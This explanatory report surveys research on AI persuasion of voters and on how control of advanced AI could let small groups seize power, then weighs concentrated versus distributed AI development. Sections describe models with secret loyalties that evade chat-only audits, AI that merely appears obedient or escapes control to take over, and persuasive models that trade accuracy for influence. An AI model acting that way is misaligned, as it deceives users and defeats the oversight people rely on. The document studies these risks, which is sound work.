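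Post-training mattered more than size. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a second model choose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with open weights. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. Someone who wants a persuasive model therefore does not need to control a frontier model, though a frontier developer still has far more users to persuade.

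Hause Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with AI models affected voters' preferences in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). In the late summer of 2024, over 2,300 Americans rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, talked for about six minutes with a model that argued for one of them, and rated them again. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. It describes the larger shift as roughly four times that of the traditional advertisements researchers tested in the two previous elections.

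Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the shift of almost 4 points to the pro-Trump model instead. The counts of people who changed their vote fit the first account better. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that, among people who had not planned to vote for the model's candidate, one in 21 came to support Harris and one in 35 came to support Trump.

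Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points. Americans may have had firmer opinions because both candidates were so familiar. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment does not show how much a model could sway voters who think they are getting neutral help.

By 2026 the models were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a later test against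 debaters who had received extra coaching, the AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply.

The same study has the longest follow-up so far, with 2,782 of the participants questioned again five to ten months later. Among them, the effect of one conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was small but still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

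### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants chatted with a model that argued for one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. They were more likely to sign than participants who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

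The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If voting works the same way, a biased model could affect an election by getting one side's supporters to turn out, without changing anyone's mind. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, which takes a minute.

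In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and found no remaining effect on donations.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. The share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. OpenAI's own changes to the model had a similar effect. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

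The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to produce many supporting facts, because a model apparently runs out of true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but not more persuasive. A developer could therefore make its model more honest without necessarily making it less persuasive.

Readers are poor at spotting these errors. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. David Rand, a senior author of both the Nature and the Science studies, adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built from accurate claims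 can still mislead by omission.

### Whether warnings help

Warnings have reduced how far models that argue a case change people's opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before the conversation, saying that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference. The notice did not noticeably reduce participants' trust in AI in general.

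Warning people that a model is biased can also make its accurate answers less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning cut persuasion by 28% and reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. A politician who calls a model biased can therefore make supporters less receptive to its correct answers.

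With slanted writing suggestions, however, warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, according to Particle.news. One possible reason is that people can answer back in a conversation but not when they are using autocomplete. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants in conversations who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. If further studies confirm this difference, warnings are least useful against slanted writing suggestions, where bias is hardest to notice.

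### An illustrative election

A simple calculation shows how small shifts could add up. The numbers are illustrative and do not forecast any election.

Suppose 150 million people vote, and a fifth of them, 30 million, consult the same biased model about the election. If 2% of them switch to the candidate the model favours, that is 600,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 1.2 million votes, or 0.8 percentage points.

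| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 150 million | A round number close to the turnout in recent American presidential elections |
| Voters who consult this one model | 1 in 5 | A guess; total user numbers don't show how many people ask about an election |
| Users who switch sides | 2 in 100 | A guess; the nearest measurement comes from models that argued openly for a candidate |
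| Direction of the switches | All one way | An assumption that the model has the same slant for everyone |
| Shift that lasts until election day | All of it | An assumption that favours a large effect |

The third input can be compared with Lin's experiment. If half of the 30 million already support the favoured candidate, all 600,000 switches have to come from the other 15 million, which is 4 in 100 of them. Lin's figures of one in 35 and one in 21 are about 3 and 5 in 100, so the guess lies within the range measured for an openly persuasive model. However, some of the people behind those figures may have been undecided or not planning to vote, and each of them would change the gap by one vote instead of two. No comparable figure exists for a model that slants ordinary help.

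The result depends heavily on how much of the shift lasts until the election. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and 40% of the shift remained, as happened with policy opinions in Britain, 240,000 votes would change and the gap would move by 0.32 points. If only 14% remained, roughly the share left after five to ten months, the gap would move by about 0.11 points. Even that could decide a very close race, but it would not change the outcome of most elections.

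### Why the real effect could be smaller or larger

Researchers paid people in these experiments to talk about politics, which guaranteed their attention. The median conversation in the 2026 comparison with experts lasted 14 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a candidate while making dinner gives it much less opportunity to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 study, regard this lack of attention as perhaps the main limit on AI persuasion outside a survey. The British participants stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two, so some of their interest was probably genuine.

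Participants also heard only one side and gave their opinion almost immediately. Real voters later hear from friends, newspapers and the opposing campaign. They can also choose between models, whose slants may partly cancel out. In Convovo's test, for example, OpenAI's model nearly always picked the Democrat and Grok usually picked the Republican. The slants would cancel out less if one model had many more users or if people chose the model they already agreed with, though in the second case the models would have fewer people to convert.

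Other conditions outside the laboratory, above all repetition, could make the effect larger. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for years may meet the same slant hundreds of times, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the arrival of Fox News, which began in 1996, persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That is more than the 2% in the example, and it comes from real elections. The comparison is rough, however, because Fox News is a channel about politics and most conversations with an assistant are about something else.

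People may also trust an assistant more than they would a campaigner. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 15% of participants whose opinion the writing assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise. If an assistant has just fixed someone's spreadsheet or explained a medical test, that person may be more likely to trust what it says about tax policy.

A slant in a popular model also reaches supporters of every party at once and pushes them all in the same direction. Campaigns rarely manage this, because opponents can see their advertisements and reply to them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population. In it, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations".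 In their 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, developers could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

To measure the long-term effect directly, someone would have to randomly assign people either a slanted or an unslanted version of their everyday assistant for months, then compare how the two groups voted. Outside researchers could try this with a few thousand volunteers. A large developer could run most of it on millions of its own users by changing the system prompt, and would not need to tell anyone.

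## Could control of advanced AI let a small group take power?

A biased model may change how people vote, but the voters still decide. Taking power without them has always required soldiers, officials and money, and therefore the help of many people who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could replace those people, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize control of an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

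The AI in this scenario would be better than top human experts at developing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could control robots that do a soldier's job. Nobody has yet staged a coup using such AI. The argument that one is possible is based on how rulers have held power so far and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to patrol the capital, run the tax office and staff the prisons. These people can refuse, work slowly or leave.

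Political scientists model a coup as a coordination game, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong that maps research on the subject. An officer who joins a failed coup can expect prison or worse, so each officer wants to be on the side the others will choose. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

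If a coup needed 50 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each had a 95% chance of obeying whatever the others did, all 50 would obey only about 8% of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a little reluctance in each person can still add up to a strong check. If 50 copies of one model replaced the officers, they would probably all respond to the order in the same way because they share the same weights, so the chance that all of them obey would be close to 95%.

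Identical copies could also make a coup harder. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse them. Replacing soldiers with AI shifts the decision about whether to obey from many individual soldiers to the few people who determine how the model behaves.

### AI workers that obey one leader

Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces, but doubts that it will always be enough. Even leaders who aren't planning a coup have everyday reasons to want obedient staff. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some employees want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity. In another, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law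 and the head of state, before anyone has settled what the robots should do when the two conflict.

It is hard to settle in advance when a military AI should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law is, and a robot may lack the information to determine who is right. Forethought notes that the AI systems militaries had in 2025 were designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for complying with the law. To guard against a coup, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. Commanders may not trust a machine to make that choice, and a leader could use AI to write a legal justification persuasive enough that the weapon obeys.

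### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a system that matches human experts, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The copies could work around the clock on weapons, hacking or political strategy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, any of whom could have revealed what they knew.

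Forethought expects fewer organisations to have the best systems as training costs rise, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Within each project, fewer people may have full access. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees, but a chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. Human researchers today have to use the models and can see what they are capable of, but a company will need fewer of these researchers once AI does the research.

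Faster research would make any delay in sharing new models more important. Suppose the public gets each new model three months after the company's leaders do. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, those three months would contain as much progress as 30 months do now.

### Secret loyalties and who can find them

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its employer or the public but really serves someone else, who need not hold any office. A general who commands troops openly has to give orders that others can hear, whereas the person a model secretly serves could wait to act until the model was in use throughout the government and the armed forces.

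In April 2025, Forethought judged that nobody could easily plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work and the known examples of deceptive models were easy to detect. If AI takes over the research, human colleagues will no longer be there to notice. A company's internal models could then pass a loyalty on to their successors, including systems the company later sells to the military, so inspecting only the finished military system may be too late.

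An inspector's chances of finding a hidden loyalty in a model depend heavily on what they can access. Someone who can only chat with the model sees how it behaves in the situations they think to try, and a loyalty that rarely affects its behaviour may not appear in any of them. With the weights, an inspector can also study the calculations inside the model, although researchers can interpret these only in part. With the training data and code, an inspector can look for whatever taught the model to favour someone, if the developer hands over complete and genuine records. In a test on small open models, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers with only chat access mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data found it.

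It also matters who inspects a model for secret loyalties. A company's own staff have the best access, but they work for the project's leaders, whom Forethought considers the people most likely to benefit from a secret loyalty. A government inspector has legal power but may answer to an official who wants a loyal model. Independent outsiders have less reason to hide what they find, but they usually get less access and may have to use weaker AI tools to examine the model. If one company is far ahead of all others, it may be the only organisation competent to inspect its own models.

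According to Forethought, people hiding a loyalty may not always succeed, because methods of detection should improve as well, and detection may turn out to be no harder than concealment. But even a good method will fail if the people using it cannot see the data.

### From loyal systems to a coup

These advantages reinforce one another. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build secretly loyal models, and a head of state with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal weapons past the legislature. Forethought describes four ways someone could then use military AI to take over a country.

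| Route | Who could use it | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | A head of state or senior officer | Autonomous weapons that obey that person even against the law |
| Secret loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI company | Military systems that have passed inspection despite the loyalty |
| Hacking | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders | Many autonomous weapons already in service |
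| Secret build-up of a new force | A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI | Means of designing and making weapons unnoticed |

None of these requires control of a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters stopped other units from intervening.

AI could also help people take power by older methods. A president could use obedient AI systems in the civil service to watch opponents, censor critics and search the constitution for loopholes, gradually weakening elections and courts. This could happen without robot soldiers, though police and officials would have to cooperate, at least until AI could do their work too.

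### Losing influence without a coup

In the September 2026 post that launched AI Futures, the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, team leader Dean Ball argues that governments have had to bargain with their populations because they depended on human labour. People served as soldiers, police and officials, and taxes on people's income paid for this work. Autonomous weapons and automated offices could replace that labour, and data centres could provide the revenue. People could then keep the right to vote but lose the bargaining power that made governments listen. Ball writes in a personal capacity, but OpenAI is one of the companies whose power is in question.

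Oil-producing states offer a rough historical comparison. Many of them are funded by oil rather than by taxes on their citizens' wages, and according to the LessWrong post, such states usually have a poor political record. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they exist before it arrives.

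*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the same dependence from the government's side. Even a selfish government has a reason to look after its people, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, that reason would largely disappear. Workers now receive about 55% of economic output, according to the LessWrong post. As AI replaces labour, more of the income would go to the owners of capital, who are far fewer than workers and could spend some of it on political influence.

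In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagined an America where elections continue and the candidate who promises voters the most generous material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. No one in this scenario has to break the law or send in troops, so it would be hard to say when citizens should have resisted.

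Citizens could also lose the ability to see what is happening. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, and people ask their personal AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea. The advisers run on the two companies' models and argue persuasively in favour. The persuasion experiments make part of this plausible, but most of the shift in opinion they measured faded within months. For the scenario to work, the shift would have to last for years and survive contrary information.

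*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone trying to take it, so rules against coups would not prevent this. A company that keeps human staff loses business to one that uses cheaper and better AI, and governments and cultural institutions face similar pressure to replace people. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them. Humanity as a whole, including the people who seemed to be in charge, may end up with little influence.

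### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026) puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This is one author's estimate, published in Forethought's newsletter and posted on LessWrong under the name nonplus. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company.

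The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen, the estimate adds 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability of this outcome. The estimate also excludes coups that use AI that only seems obedient. According to Forethought's 2025 paper, such coups are possible too, and the AI might later seize power for itself.

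The 23% figure differs from the probability of a coup because it excludes cases where a group takes over one country and goes no further, since that group would not control the future. 80,000 Hours notes that even the most powerful government today does not make all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government could still be far from controlling everything. Forethought responds that rapid progress might give the country leading in AI such a large advantage that whoever ruled it could dominate the others.

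The author combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe come from no validated method and mislead policymakers who treat them like other forecasts, though they do not object to forecasting in general. They were writing about existential risk and did not discuss the 23%, but their objection also applies to it because there is no record of similar events to check it against. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can examine the reason for it, which is that a company, unlike a head of government, has to get past its own government.

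Estimates of when AI might be powerful enough vary just as much. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI agents acting on their own could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of that view, which gives a one-in-three chance of AI strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow. Christiano is describing AI that has escaped human control. A human plotter would need AI with many of the same abilities, but would also need it to stay obedient and, unlike the AI, would risk prison.

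### Would rival AI projects prevent it?

If several groups had equally good AI, each could warn about the others, find their hidden loyalties and defend against their attacks. Ball wants this kind of balance, in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

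No leading developer currently dominates AI computing power. OpenAI, the largest user among them, had about a tenth of the world's total in December 2025, based on estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI. According to 80,000 Hours, power could stay balanced if AI research speeds up only briefly, allowing slower companies to catch up, or if competition keeps making better models available to everyone.

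But a company could pull ahead through better methods as well as more chips. If its AI improved itself quickly, rivals a few months behind might not be able to detect what it had done. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several. Rivalry between companies also does little to restrain a head of government who has legal power over all of them. If an army bought its AI systems from four competing suppliers and required every system to obey the president, the president would still control the whole force. Using several suppliers would mainly protect against a secret loyalty or weakness in one supplier's products.

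### State power over companies

A government can arrest a company's leaders, cut off its electricity or order other firms to stop supplying it. AI companies are especially vulnerable because they rely on other firms' chips and data centres. A company leader planning a coup would need to avoid detection until the AI was strong enough to defeat the state, or would need allies within the state. This is a good reason to expect fewer coups by companies, provided officials can tell what a company's internal models can do.

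The American government showed some of its power over a frontier developer in 2026. Anthropic had refused to sign a contract with the Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use Anthropic's models for autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports that the department labelled the company a "supply chain threat". The label would have forced companies including Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and in May the two sides were still in court and negotiating privately.

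The dispute supports the claim that a state can threaten a developer's survival without taking over its offices. It also shows why the estimate assigns most of the risk to heads of government, since a government that can restrain a company could also force it to drop its own limits on use. Courts can block this only while the government obeys them. The government also depended on the developer. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that the military had come to rely on one provider that wanted to impose its own policy preferences.

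### The need for physical force

A model in a data centre cannot occupy a parliament or guard a prison, so today people would have to do it. Three of Forethought's four routes to a military coup therefore depend on armed forces first adopting weapons that can replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task.

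A group that secretly built a private force would not have to wait for the military to adopt AI, but it would need factories, which take sites, materials, electricity and time. A government that noticed the factories could intervene while the force was still small. Superhuman AI might speed up the work or design weapons that need less of it, but how much it would help is a guess.

Plotters would also have to keep the country running. Strikes and civil disobedience have brought down governments because farms, ports and power stations need workers. AI could replace striking office staff well before it could replace striking dockers and electricians, unless robots improved as quickly as software. For now, the need for physical force is the strongest objection to the idea that AI alone could carry out a coup. The objection is weaker for a head of government who already commands soldiers and police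 and uses AI to gradually reduce how many of them must cooperate.

### Fear of someone else's coup

People who would never seize power out of ambition might do it to stop somebody worse. In another of Forethought's invented scenarios, Nathan Reeves, the head of a national AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. He follows the advice of an AI that only he can use and has all future systems made secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

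Reeves's reasoning makes some sense, because if a rival is really about to take permanent control, waiting could be worse than acting first. But the rival can reason the same way about Reeves, and each side's precautions will look to the other like preparations for a coup. Secret loyalties make this worse because neither side can prove that it has not planted one. Anyone with access to a powerful enough system could also use the same justification, which depends entirely on a private judgement of other people's intentions. The person making that judgement stands to gain from it and may be relying on the advice of an AI that nobody else can question.

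The same fear exists between countries. The two largest routes in the November estimate are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and a democratic leader combining forces with a leading AI company. The threat of the first is also the most persuasive reason a leader could give for the second. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, for example, fear of China leads the American government to merge all AI development under one secret council, and a few executives end up controlling it.

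Forethought hopes that self-interest will lead powerful people to support strong protections now, such as outside audits and shared access to the best systems. Most of them have good reason to do so because they do not yet know who would win a contest for control. That reason will weaken for anyone who comes to believe they are winning.

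## What are the arguments for and against keeping advanced AI in few hands?

The danger of a coup is a reason to spread control of advanced AI among many organisations. But each additional company or government with its own frontier model is another place where thieves could steal the weights, and another group that could misuse the model or release it carelessly. People who take all these dangers seriously still disagree about how many organisations should have frontier models, because reducing one danger tends to increase another.

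### Security, misuse and racing

One argument for keeping advanced AI in few hands is that it would be easier to protect from theft. A thief who wants a frontier model can target the least secure organisation that has one. If only one organisation had such a model, a government could concentrate its best protection there. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument for merging the West's efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money to spend on each.

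Misuse is also easier to prevent with few holders, as long as they keep the weights to themselves. But a customer turned away by one company can try the next, so what a persistent customer can get depends largely on the least careful company. Regulators can check the safeguards of three companies far more thoroughly than those of three hundred.

Competing developers also have a reason to hurry, because a company that spends six more months testing a model may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Merging the Western projects would remove most of this pressure. However, Forethought points out that teams inside one project can race each other too, and that regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and some customers will pay for a safer product if they can recognise one.

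Fewer developers would also find it easier to agree to slow down. Each company has to trust or check all the others, which is easier with three companies than with twenty, and a single company that kept going could take business from the rest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

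Centralisation's effect on the race between countries is harder to predict. If American developers were nine months ahead of China's, they could spend six months on safety work and still be first, so a longer lead could allow more caution. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the lead. However, China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model weights, and stopping a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult. Forethought's best guess is that merging Western projects would intensify the race.

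### The unilateralist's curse

In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Probably only four governments had known this, and all of them had kept it secret. The magazine's staff worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy protected nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Whether or not they were right, their decision alone was enough to make the information public, even though all the others who knew it had chosen to keep it secret.

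Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to introduce a general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each acts on a private estimate of whether the step would do good. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if even one person is optimistic enough to take it, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

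If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly taking the step, and their errors are independent, the chance that nobody takes it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For AI, the step might be releasing a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. The table uses a 5% chance of error for each actor.

| Number of actors | Each acts alone, independent errors | Each acts alone, half of the risk shared | Majority vote, independent errors |
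|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | Less than one in a million |

The second column of percentages shows how the risk changes when the actors' mistakes are not fully independent. It assumes that half of each actor's risk comes from a mistake they would all make together. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run similar tests, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. If they shared all their mistakes, twenty actors would be no more dangerous than one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges in a note that real actors' information is unlikely to be independent.

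Assuming that every actor has the same 5% chance of error can understate the risk of having many actors. A larger group is more likely to include somebody reckless, and one actor with a 50% chance of error brings the total to at least 50% whatever the others do. The arithmetic also applies to repeated decisions. A single developer that makes twenty such choices, each with an independent 5% chance of error, has the same 64% chance of going wrong at least once.

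The last column suggests that the curse is a better argument for deciding together than for a single holder. Five actors who vote make far fewer mistakes than one who decides alone, if their errors are independent and the minority obeys the result. Voting cannot correct a mistake they all share, so if half of the risk were shared, the error rate would stay at about 2.5% however many people voted.

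Actors can also reduce the risk without communicating, by asking why nobody else has taken the step. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, applies this reasoning to researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper. With fifteen researchers who are each right 75% of the time, a harmful paper would appear about 99% of the time if everyone acted on their own impression. Under the best strategy the post derives, a researcher who thinks the paper is good publishes it only about 15% of the time. By its formulas, this cuts the chance of a harmful publication to about 43% but also leaves a useful paper unpublished about 18% of the time.

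Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one party's mistake can block a beneficial step. If five parties must all approve the step and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A rule that requires everyone's consent to release a model would prevent reckless releases, but it would also block some useful ones, possibly including a security fix.

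Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity either. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries, which is the main objection in a post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An employee who exposed a secret loyalty in a company's model would also be acting unilaterally. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues add that a norm of deferring to the group can strengthen already powerful groups that society would rather see fall apart, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

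### One fault, one theft and no rival

If hospitals, banks and armies all depended on one model, a fault in it would affect all of them at once. The fault would also be harder to notice, because they would have no independently trained model to compare it with.

Concentrating the weights in one project also makes that project a more valuable target. Forethought expects it to have stronger security but also to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. Some weaknesses depend more on total size than on the number of projects, because a very large project has many employees whom a spy could recruit and many buildings to guard. As a rough comparison, if five separate projects each had an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. Merging them would make theft less likely only if the merged project kept its own risk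 below 23%. A successful thief would also get the product of everyone's combined work. Governments could instead impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

A sole developer would have no rival to expose a secret loyalty or other abuse. Outsiders would also lose bargaining power. Companies now sell their best models largely because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself, raise prices or refuse access, and nobody could buy anything comparable elsewhere. It would probably work more closely with the government than competing companies would, leaving fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

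*All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-meaning AI. It compares the case for central control with past security scares in the United States, such as the McCarthy period, when there were Soviet spies but the protection wasn't worth the freedoms people gave up for it. Sam Altman made a similar argument in August 2026, saying that people frightened by AI's risks may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so give control to a few (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*). The comparison works less well for a technology that could let a small group kill millions of people, because one failure could do more harm than decades of excessive caution.

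### Fewer values and fewer experiments

Any small group that controls advanced AI will leave out most of the moral views people hold. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should share power for the long-term future to go well. Suppose one person in 10,000 has unusually good values and would devote great resources to them. A group of ten would almost certainly not include such a person, but a group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance of including one. The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, except that here the rare person does good. Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody who would destroy a great deal if they could. After weighing several such effects, the essay arrives at an estimate of 10,000 to a million powerholders.

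That range depends heavily on guesses. The essay's estimates of how common the good actors are run from one in four people to one in a million. The essay also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, although a small group that seized power would probably consist of colleagues with similar views. According to the essay, the true optimum is probably higher than this range, partly because its model ignores fairness. Even if the range is right, a million people could share power by voting on what one AI model does. Giving each of them a copy of the weights would create a million places from which to steal it.

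The economist Carl Benedikt Frey warns that concentration could also slow innovation. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's planned centre for electronics, with Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different ideas. Central planning can work when the goal is clear and the task is to do a known thing better. It does badly when nobody knows which approach will succeed, because planners may fund a single approach that fails. Frey credits American competition law with keeping the computer industry open, for example by breaking up the telephone monopoly AT&T.

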